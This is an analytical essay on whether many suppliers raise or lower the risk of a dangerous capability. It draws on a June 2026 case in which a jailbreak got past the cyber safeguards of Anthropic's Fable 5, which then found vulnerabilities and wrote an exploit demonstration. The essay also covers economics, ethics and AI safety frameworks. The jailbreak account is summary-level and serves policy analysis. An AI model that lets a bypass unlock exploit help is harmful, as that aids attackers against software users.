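# Whether the Hazard of a Dangerous Capability Depends on How Many Suppliers Provide It

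## The question, and a dispute that raised it in June 2026

Some products help most of the people who use them but can do great harm in the hands of a few, or when something fails at the company that makes them. Examples include advanced AI models, synthetic DNA, nuclear technology and strong encryption. Usually more than one company or state offers them. Anyone who wants to limit the harm therefore has to ask whether another supplier increases the danger, leaves it unchanged, or even reduces it. The answer affects what a careful company should do when its rivals are less careful, and whether a government gains anything by restraining one firm.

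In June 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic fell out over a case of this kind.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy restrictions on cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small number of vetted organisations, which use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model when a user appears to be asking for help with a cyberattack.

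Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or way round those classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code that demonstrated how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to an 11 June call about another matter, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

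The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, but it did not. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

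Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass, and defenders used them for such work every day. Anthropic added that if the government held every developer to this standard, new model launches would more or less stop. At the end of the month, it reported that Opus 4.8 (an older Anthropic model), GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

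Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the results, but it had outside support. More than a hundred security specialists, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. SC Media reported that the letter named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models with similar abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

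The government disputed the comparison. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not meet the bar Mythos had set. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a fuller argument from David Sacks, a presidential adviser. He described the bypass as a breach of the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denies any refusal. If Sacks is right about the breach, GPT-5.5 is the wrong comparison, because its guardrails do not hold back abilities like those of Mythos.

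Officials also claimed technical backing. One told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He gave no results from that evaluation in the exchange that S&P Global (2026) reported. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that British government testers had announced progress towards a much broader bypass of Fable 5, but Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet completed one.

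The two sides disagreed about a fact, namely how much access Amazon's technique gave. If it gave a user only what GPT-5.5 gives anyway, Anthropic's comparison holds. If it opened up the full abilities of Mythos, the comparison fails by Anthropic's own account, since the company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stamos made the same distinction. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming to have got Fable to search the whole Linux kernel for bugs. The public evidence better supports the narrow reading, because the named people who discuss the report's content describe routine code review. The officials who read it otherwise may hold evidence they have not released.

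The government was also worried about who had access to Mythos. Around the start of June, shortly before the launch, the administration had threatened export controls because, according to the White House, Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer, a global telecommunications firm, without any such threat. Whichever account is right, the comparison doesn't address this concern, because it only shows that GPT-5.5 can find the same bugs as Fable.

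Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier which, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warning of serious jailbreaks, and had begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The underlying model and the rival products had not changed. In the statements quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them, and did not mention GPT-5.5.

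### Three questions that the dispute ran together

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office that four members of the House of Representatives sent to Lutnick on 18 June, asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer, whether other public models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. These questions were about the weak point in the government's case. But full answers would not have settled the dispute, because the participants in June were talking about three different things.

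Officials mostly addressed how harmful the capability could be. A model that can find unknown flaws in important software and combine them into an attack could do serious damage, no matter who sold it. A rival model with the same ability would not reduce that damage.

Anthropic addressed how much risk it added as one supplier. It argued that its safeguards brought Fable's risks down to a level "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Export law makes a similar comparison in its test of foreign availability, under which officials ask whether buyers abroad can get an equivalent elsewhere. An argument of this form can be correct without establishing whether the existing level of risk is tolerable.

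Hardly anyone in the dispute asked how much risk all the suppliers create together, though Jassy came close. Herrera and Nolan report that he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including other companies'. Anthropic's warning that the standard would halt the whole industry also bears on this question. If every model on the market can do what Fable did, that is a reason either to leave Fable alone or to look harder at the other models, depending on how dangerous that capability is.

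Lutnick's instrument suited only one of these. He used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Even if the letter is legally sound, it binds only the company that receives it. But according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, another supplier, OpenAI, held back the full launch of GPT-5.6, its next model, at the government's request.

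### The terms

A supplier's *capability* is what it enables a customer to do. A shop that copies door keys, for example, enables a customer to get a working copy of any key. This capability is *dual-use* because it has both legitimate uses, such as making a spare for a family, and seriously harmful ones, such as making a copy for a burglar who borrowed the key for an hour. The *hazard* is the harm that the capability could cause if somebody misused it or it failed, whoever supplies it. For key copying, that harm is mostly burglary.

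The shop is a *supplier*, a term for any company, laboratory or state that makes a capability available to others or builds one only for its own use. A *safeguard* is any measure a supplier takes that reduces misuse, theft or failure. The shop might ask for proof of address, or lock up its blanks at night.

*Total risk* is the probability and severity of harm from all the suppliers together, here every key shop in town. *Marginal risk* is the difference that one supplier or product makes relative to a *baseline*, the state of the world used for comparison, and it is undefined until someone states that baseline. Suppose a fourth shop wants to open. It appears to help burglars a great deal if the baseline is a town with no key shops, but it may add no risk if the baseline is the three shops already open. Both statements can be true, so people who don't state their baselines can argue for a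 long time without noticing that they agree.

The baseline for marginal risk also changes over time. One of the four criteria on Anthropic's proposed scale is "capability gain", which measures how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. This is very nearly marginal risk with the current market as the baseline. A jailbreak that scores high in June could score low the following spring just because rival models had caught up, even though an attacker could do as much damage with it as before.

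### Total risk as a function of the number of suppliers

Let *n* be the number of suppliers of a capability and *R(n)* the total risk when there are *n* of them. One way to put a number on it is expected harm per year: take each possible harm, multiply its probability by its severity, and add up the results. The risk that the last supplier adds is then

*R(n) − R(n−1)*.

*R(0)* is the risk with no suppliers, and it can be above zero because burglars can also use crowbars. A town with no key shop might have 20 burglaries a year, rising to 30 when one shop opens. If three more shops open, the number stays at 30, because a burglar needs only one copy of a key. *R(4) − R(3)* is then zero, so closing any one of the four shops would prevent no burglaries, but together they account for *R(4) − R(0)*, which is ten burglaries a year. Anthropic could likewise have been right about how much risk Fable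 added while Jassy was right to worry about the total.

In that town, adding shops after the first does not change *R*. This pattern fits harms for which a wrongdoer needs the capability once and can get it anywhere, because a buyer turned away by one seller goes to the next. Finding known, minor flaws in a piece of software is a plausible example, if Anthropic's test results are correct.

*R* rises when each supplier adds an independent chance of something going wrong, as with theft. Every key shop has its own drawer of uncollected copies, and every developer of a powerful model has its own systems to defend. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised people used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model in April. A second company with an equally strong model would have been a second target. Laboratory accidents with dangerous pathogens look similar.

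*R* can also fall. Defenders use the same tools as attackers, so a harm that defenders can prevent by acting in time may become rarer when more of them have access or when they don't all depend on one supplier. In the keys example, this would be like adding a fourth shop that also fits better locks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden loss of the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. With another equally capable supplier, the allies could have kept working.

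A single product can have all of these harms at once, so its overall curve is their sum and may well rise at first and flatten later. Writing *R* as a function of *n* alone wrongly treats the suppliers as interchangeable. Four shops that check addresses are not the same as three that do and one that doesn't. The suppliers in June also differed, since GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 may have found the same bugs, but only one of them was built on Mythos.

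## What one supplier adds when others sell the same thing

When Anthropic pointed out in June that GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs as Fable 5, it was using an old defence. Arms dealers have long said that refusing a customer would achieve nothing because someone else would make the sale. This defence depends on whether rivals would in fact make the sale, and on a moral claim about what follows if they would. Philosophers have mostly examined the moral claim. Economists study what rivals would do, and can sometimes estimate it.

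### "If we do not supply it, someone else will"

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a paper on people who excuse what they do by saying it changes nothing. People use this excuse in two situations. A weapons scientist may say somebody else would take the job anyway, and a driver may say the exhaust from one car is too little to hurt anyone.

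Glover's best-known example addresses the driver's excuse. A hundred armed bandits reach a village where a hundred unarmed people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one villager's lunch and eats it. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each of them takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as the week before. Glover concluded that whoever contributes a hundredth of a harm has done a hundredth of that harm, even if nobody can perceive that hundredth by itself. He called this the principle of divisibility.

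The principle doesn't help against the scientist's excuse. If one bandit stays at home and a new recruit takes his place, the villagers lose as many beans as before. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he couldn't simply dismiss the excuse, but he insisted that people who make it also count the side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

Two years earlier another British philosopher, Bernard Williams, had described a case in which refusing looks even worse. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this was a reason to doubt that only consequences matter.

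Derek Parfit answered these excuses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, because the other's shot was enough. If an act harms someone only when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, then neither X nor Y harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes nobody worse off. To keep passers-by out of the set, he limited it to the acts of the smallest group who, by all acting differently, would have prevented the harm.

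In the town with four key shops, all four would have to close to prevent the ten extra burglaries a year. On Parfit's account, the four together cause the harm, although no single shop adds to it while the others are open.

Parfit's reply therefore blocks the step from "my marginal risk is zero" to "I have done nothing wrong", but it doesn't show that withdrawing would do any good. An owner who closes out of conscience loses their income, leaves the town with 30 burglaries a year, and may reasonably ask whom the sacrifice helped. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept all of this and still find a reason to get the four owners to close together, or to get the council to make them, though not a reason for one owner to close alone. So the two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a single supplier should stop.

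All these examples also assume that every customer the scientist or the shopkeeper turns away gets served elsewhere, but in most markets some don't.

### How much the other sellers make up

The replacement rate is the share of one supplier's withdrawn supply that other suppliers replace. If a company sells 100 fewer units and its rivals respond by selling 70 more, the rate is 70%.

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838 how a small number of sellers behave when each of them chooses how much to sell, and his model is simple enough to give the rate exactly. Let there be *n* identical sellers who together sell *Q* units. The more they sell, the lower the price, according to *P = a − bQ*, where *a* is the price at which nobody buys and *b* is the drop in price per extra unit. Each unit costs *c* to make. If the sellers competed until the price fell to cost, they would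 sell

*S = (a − c)/b*

units, which is the fully competitive amount.

A Cournot seller stops earlier. Selling one more unit earns the margin on that unit, *a − bQ − c*, but it also lowers the price of all the units the seller already sells. With *q* units of its own, the seller loses *bq* that way. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

*a − bQ − c = bq*.

Because the sellers are identical, each sells *q = Q/n*. Putting that into the equation and dividing by *b* gives *S − Q = Q/n*, and so

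*Q = S × n/(n+1)*.

Now suppose one seller decides, for reasons of conscience, to sell only *x* units and sticks to it. The other *n−1* sellers still follow the stopping rule. If each of them sells *y*, the rule becomes *S − x − (n−1)y = y*, so *y = (S − x)/n*, and together they sell

*(n−1)/n × (S − x)*.

For each unit that the conscientious seller gives up, the others therefore sell *(n−1)/n* of a unit more, so total sales fall by only *1/n* of the cut. Because the relation is linear, this holds whether the seller makes a small cut or leaves the market.

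| Sellers (*n*) | Total sales, as a share of the competitive amount | Replacement rate | Fall in total sales if one seller leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 1% |

One of ten sellers holds a tenth of the market, but total sales fall by only 1% when it leaves. If all ten leave, sales fall to zero. A single seller in a crowded market is therefore close to the position of one key shop among four, except that a little of the supply it withdraws is not replaced.

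The 90% replacement rate depends on how the sellers compete. If they sell identical goods, compete on price and can serve any number of customers, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost. A third can then leave without changing anything, so the rate is 100%. The rate can also be much lower than 90%. In Cournot's model, rivals can expand at constant cost, but many real suppliers pay more for each extra unit because staff, machines or raw materials run short. If the next unit costs *c + dq* rather than *c*, the same steps give a replacement rate of *b(n−1)/(bn + d)*. With ten sellers, *b* = 1 and *d* = 10, the rate is 45%.

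AI suppliers differ widely in how easily they can replace a rival that leaves the market. A company that runs its model on its own scarce chips can't take on the rival's customers right away. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, costs almost nothing to copy, although someone still has to pay for the computers that run it.

### A monopoly in harmful goods

When a product has fewer sellers, less of it is sold. This is the standard complaint against monopolies in bread or medicine, because people who would gladly have paid what the product costs to make go without it. The American economist James Buchanan saw that the same effect is a benefit when the product is harmful. A monopolist in illegal gambling or narcotics restricts output to raise the price, so the public gets less gambling and fewer drugs than competing criminals would have supplied.

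Buchanan presented this at a conference in the summer of 1972, and the proceedings appeared in *The Economics of Crime and Punishment* (Rottenberg, 1973). *Defense of Organized Crime* (Buchanan, 1972) also argues that beyond a certain level, extra police spending no longer brings a proportionate fall in crime, and that at that level the police can watch a few large groups more cheaply than many small ones.

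*Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads* (Hemel, 2017) illustrates the argument with a numerical example. The paper asks whether the US government should have let the brewers Anheuser-Busch InBev and SABMiller merge without requiring the sale of SABMiller's American business first. In its imaginary beer market, *a* is 10, *b* is 1 and a beer costs 2 to make. Competing brewers sell 8 beers at a price of 2. Each beer also does 4 units of harm to people other than the drinker, such as road accidents and public health costs, so its full cost is 6. Only 4 of the 8 beers are worth 6 or more to the person who drinks them. A monopolist maximises its profit by selling exactly 4, at a price of 6.

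The match is exact because Hemel, as he admits, chose numbers that produce it. He measures waste by adding up how far the full cost of each beer that shouldn't have been sold exceeds its value to the drinker. By this measure, competition wastes 8 units and monopoly none. If each beer does 5 units of harm instead, the right number of beers is 3. The monopolist still sells one too many, but monopoly reduces the waste from 12.5 to 0.5. If the harm is 3, the monopolist sells one beer too few, and the waste from the missing sale is again 0.5.

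By Cournot's formula, three brewers would sell 6 beers and waste 2 units, three quarters less than very many brewers would waste. Two brewers would sell about 5.3 beers and waste roughly 0.9 units. A market with two or three sellers would therefore provide most of what Buchanan wanted from a monopoly, if the sellers behave as Cournot supposed.

Hemel still prefers a tax equal to the harm, which would cut sales just as much but send the money to the government instead of the brewers. He tentatively supports relaxing merger rules, but only where such a tax is politically infeasible. The risks he lists also apply to other products. A seller who can charge every customer a different price has no reason to restrict output, because it can charge keen buyers more and still sell to the rest at a lower price. High profits on one harmful product may encourage people to invent others, and a large, rich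 producer is better able to lobby against the tax Hemel prefers.

Other critics accepted Buchanan's arithmetic but doubted that criminal markets work that way. Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, looked at crimes such as gambling, in which the customer is willing. There the police in effect sell criminals the right to operate in a district. Sisk compares the bribes to a tax that goes straight into the police budget, since they let the public spend less on the police. But the bribes are also likely to turn officers into accomplices, and because it is costly to check what officers do about such crimes, Sisk thinks bribery will probably develop wherever the law bans these activities. He adds a harm that Buchanan left out, but he still ranks monopoly above competition because monopoly reduces the volume of crime.

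Peter Reuter's doubts are more damaging, because he questions whether the monopolies exist. In the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), he builds on his study with Jonathan Rubinstein of illegal lotteries, loansharking and bookmaking in New York in the mid-1970s. They found many small, short-lived businesses competing with one another. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed badly, because it could neither identify nor coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could use.

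Reuter thinks New York is typical, mostly because it is hard to run a large business in secret. An illegal firm has no audited accounts to show a lender and no courts to enforce its contracts. It can't advertise, and every extra employee is another person who could talk to the police. Corrupt officials can protect a monopoly only where a single agency controls enforcement. Reuter says this had been true of most illegal markets thirty years earlier but no longer was.

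Reuter also argues that violence can't sustain a monopoly unless the sellers are easy to find. People who take illegal lottery bets work face to face in known places, so a gang can threaten them, but bookmakers work by telephone and are harder to find. If one gang leader can drive out competitors with a hundred men, another can do it with a hundred and ten, and so on until the cost of the men uses up the profits. Reuter grants that a gang with an established reputation can later manage with fewer men, and that some illegal markets did have a single controller in the past.

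A gang that controls a market may also do harm in keeping control. Garoupa (1997), in *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement*, models a criminal organisation that demands payment from small criminals and wrecks the business of those who refuse. If it knows exactly what each of them earns, everyone pays and no business is wrecked. If it doesn't, it has to charge everyone the same fee, and it wrecks the businesses of those who refuse. The public may then see less gambling, but it also suffers more property damage.

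Reuter's findings don't transfer directly to legal suppliers of dangerous products. An AI company can advertise, borrow and sue, and the cost of training a frontier model keeps out rivals without violence. His contrast between lottery sellers and bookmakers is still useful. A government or a dominant company can restrict supply only if it can find the other suppliers, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can become a supplier.

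### What happened when alcohol monopolies ended

Legal monopolies offer a better test of the model than criminal ones, because they keep records. Several American states and Nordic countries have long run the retail sale of some or all alcohol themselves, and some have handed it over to private shops. Hemel counts 17 US states with a monopoly on wholesale spirits, 11 of which also ran the retail shops. (His source predates Washington State's decision to give up its system.)

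In 2012 Robert Hahn and colleagues reviewed 17 studies for the Community Guide, a programme that collects evidence on public health policies in the United States. The studies measured alcohol sales per person before and after a government opened its alcohol monopoly to private shops. Sales of the drinks that private shops could now sell rose by a median of 44%, and the middle half of the results ran from about 5% to about 123%. Nine of the studies also tracked drinks that stayed under the monopoly. Sales of those fell by a median of only 2%, so the increase did not come just from customers switching from one kind of drink to another.

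Cournot's model predicts a rise in sales when a monopoly ends, and the review found one. In the model, a move from one seller to two raises sales by a third, to three by a half, and to ten by 82%. The review's median rise of 44% lies between the figures for two and three sellers, but far more shops than that open after a privatisation. With dozens of competing shops, the model predicts a rise of nearly 100%. A quarter of the results showed rises of more than 123%, which the model cannot produce with any number of sellers.

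These mismatches have ordinary explanations. A state alcohol monopoly doesn't have to maximise its profit, so it may price above the most profitable level to reduce drinking, or below it to give voters cheap wine. Besides adding sellers, privatisation brings more shops, closer to home and open for longer, with a strong incentive to advertise. The review thus supports the claim that more sellers of a harmful product can increase its use, but it can't separate Cournot's mechanism, which works through price, from convenience.

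Two cases in the review come closer to measuring harm. After Finland let grocers sell medium-strength beer, consumption rose by an average of 1.7 litres of pure alcohol per person per year. Sweden also let grocers sell such beer but later returned it to the monopoly, after which alcohol-related harms generally declined. Each case covers one country in one period, so other factors may have contributed. The Swedish case is still useful because the decline is what one would expect when sales return to a monopoly.

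### When one buyer and one unit are enough

The alcohol results carry over only to products whose harm grows with the amount in use. Twice as much drinking means roughly twice as many accidents and diseased livers, so any cut in sales reduces the harm. Other harms can come from a single customer. If one group obtains a working design for a dangerous pathogen, it makes little difference that the supplier sold 40% fewer designs than a competitive market would have.

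Hemel's beer market shows why a monopolist's restraint would not help. When the price rises from 2 to 6, customers who value a beer at less than 6 stop buying, but those who value it at 9 continue. A terrorist group that badly wants a weapon is like the customers who value a beer at 9, so the higher price deters casual users but not the group. A safeguard based on who the customer is may stop the group.

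Harms of this kind follow the same curve as in the key shop example, so the replacement rate is 100% as long as one willing and accessible supplier remains, regardless of the rate for ordinary sales.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step method for assessing how much risk of deliberate misuse open-weight AI models add beyond closed models and older technology. The assessor names the threat, then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the defences already in place. The assessor then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

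Criminals wrote deceptive emails to trick people into giving away their passwords long before AI models existed, and existing defences such as spam filters and browser warnings work no matter who wrote the email. Demonstrating that a model can write a convincing fake message therefore proves little about the danger it adds. That would require evidence that the model gets more emails past the filters, or makes them so much cheaper to produce that the volume overwhelms people.

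Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of AI misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps in assessing risk, so there was too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They did reach a view in two cases. They judged the added risk from finding software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They thought open models already added substantial risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people, because the models made the images cheap to produce and defences were weak. The cyber judgement is from early 2024 and can't settle anything about a system like Mythos, though the method is sounder than that result.

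The framework also lets the assessor choose the baseline, and that choice can decide the answer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several baselines that people use, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The "someone else will" argument uses the last of these. The brief names three conditions that would have to hold for a company to weaken its safeguards to a competitor's level without adding any risk of misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. It calls them awareness, low switching costs and no complementarities.

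**Awareness** means that people who want to misuse a model know about the competitor's less protected one. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because a model's dangerous abilities may not be public and a would-be attacker may just try the most famous product. Their doubt seems right, though for a slightly different reason. Rankings of the most capable models are easy to find, but an attacker needs to know which model has weak safeguards, and developers don't advertise that. A company that defends itself by naming a less careful rival gives attackers this information. That didn't matter much in June, when the subject was minor bugs that were already known, but it would matter for biological weapons.

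**Low switching costs** mean that the attacker can easily move to the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases but not all, and note that switching costs could be high when moving from a closed model to an open one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a great deal of computing power and skill, so at the frontier the risk is concentrated among attackers with resources. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases such models, co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. The main argument against relying on it, also in the framework, is that once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards, they can pass the altered copy to many others, and the developer can't recall it. Switching costs can therefore start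 high when a model is released and fall within a few months.

The replacement rate for misuse is the share of refused attackers who both know of another model that would help and can use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier turns away 100 would-be attackers, 80 of them know of such a model, and 70% of those 80 can use it. Then 56 succeed elsewhere and 44 don't. If the attackers are petty fraudsters, the refusals have prevented 44 frauds, which is well worth doing.

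If a single success would be a catastrophe, the value of a refusal depends on the number of attackers. With one attacker, the refusal has a 44% chance of preventing the catastrophe. With two who act independently, both have to fail, and the chance drops to about 19%. With five, it is less than 2%. A careful supplier with careless rivals can therefore do a good deal to prevent a catastrophe that very few people would attempt, but very little if many would.

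**No complementarities** means that an attacker gains nothing by using two models instead of one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can enable more harm together than any of them alone.

This last condition most weakens the "someone else will" argument, because it can fail even when the first two hold. An attacker who knows all about the rival's model and already uses it may still get further with a second one. To show that it adds no risk, a company would have to compare the risk when both models are available with the risk when only the rival's is. A side-by-side test of the two models doesn't make that comparison.

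All three conditions concern deliberate misuse. For harm a model does to its ordinary users, such as bad health advice, Williams and colleagues expect the risk to grow with the number of people exposed. These harms are more like those of alcohol, and the Cournot figures are a better guide to them.

### How soon rivals catch up

In the cases so far, a rival's product was already on sale, but often there isn't one yet. In June, by Anthropic's own account, no other model was as good as Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. If a developer withholds a capability like that, no one else can replace it at first. The replacement rate rises to near 100% once others can offer the same thing, so the length of the delay matters most.

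By rough estimates, the delay for open-weight models has been getting shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines results from many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. That December, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a gap of four to eight months. Both later estimates predate Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

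The difference between three months and eight probably comes largely from how the lag is measured. An average over many public tests is also a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. Developers can train for public tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is for abilities that nobody tests in public. The June dispute shows how much the lag can vary by ability within a single product. Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the lag for that task was zero or less, but Stamos knew of no equal to the Mythos models for fully autonomous attacks.

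The estimates also cover only replacement by open-weight models. Another company with a closed model may catch up first, and its safeguards may be as good as those of the company that held back. Anyone with enough computing power and skill can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The open-weight lag is therefore best understood as the time until one company's refusal stops protecting anyone from well-resourced attackers. Protection from attackers without those resources lasts longer, until hardware gets cheaper or smaller models reach the same level.

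The lag also depends on what the leading company does. If it releases a product, rivals can study how it behaves, train their own models on its answers, and see from its sales that customers will pay for the ability. Rivals have none of this if the company withholds the capability, so an average lag taken from cases in which the leader released its model may be too short for cases in which it didn't. Nobody can measure the size of this effect directly, because that would require comparing two otherwise identical industries, one with the release and one without.

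The value of the delay depends on the harm. If a capability would cause a steady stream of fraud, withholding it for five months prevents only five months of fraud. Withholding helps more when the capability is finding software flaws. If defenders get the model first and use the five months to repair the flaws it finds, attackers who get the same ability later will find fewer, and the delay may permanently prevent much of the harm. Five months helps little against a pathogen if the vaccine takes five years.

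## Safety rules and export controls that take rival suppliers into account

Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 in June was an argument that the government was free to reject. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, have also written such comparisons into their own rules, as the US government did in its export regulations decades earlier. Under these rules, a company or the government may loosen a safeguard once someone else supplies the same capability. The number of suppliers can then affect total risk even where it otherwise wouldn't, because each new supplier is another chance for that condition to be met.

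### What the AI companies wrote

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it plans to have ready when a model reaches those capabilities. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one in October 2025. At least six of them compared their own risk with that of rival suppliers, openly or by implication.

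OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) contains the most detailed clause on rival suppliers. The company grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and commits to safeguards for each grade. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only on four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share enough information to support that claim.

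OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition stops two companies that both follow the rule from undercutting each other, but both can still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that has no such rule. The least careful supplier therefore determines how low the others can go. Public notice also has a drawback, because attackers can learn from it which rival to try.

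In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with a broader condition, which stayed in the policy through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

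Anthropic's clause was looser than OpenAI's because it applied even to a rival that was only on track to pass the threshold, and it didn't require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than that rival. But only Anthropic promised to lobby for a common rule, the one measure in either clause that could reduce the total hazard.

The other four companies were less explicit. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the view that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field applies them. It also kept the option of weaker security for a model that does not differ meaningfully from public models with weaker security. Microsoft said it would weigh how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models.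 Amazon set its thresholds by the "uplift" a model gives beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, and those tools may or may not include other companies' models.

Meta's February 2025 framework includes a comparison with other suppliers in its definition of danger. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies have each released a model that would let a small group make a biological weapon. On a literal reading, neither model is critical, because the group could use the other one. Parfit's example of the two gunmen and the example of the fourth key shop have the same structure. The definition therefore restrains only the first company to reach such a capability.

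### The rules in late 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Four smaller revisions followed by July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy dropped that unconditional promise.

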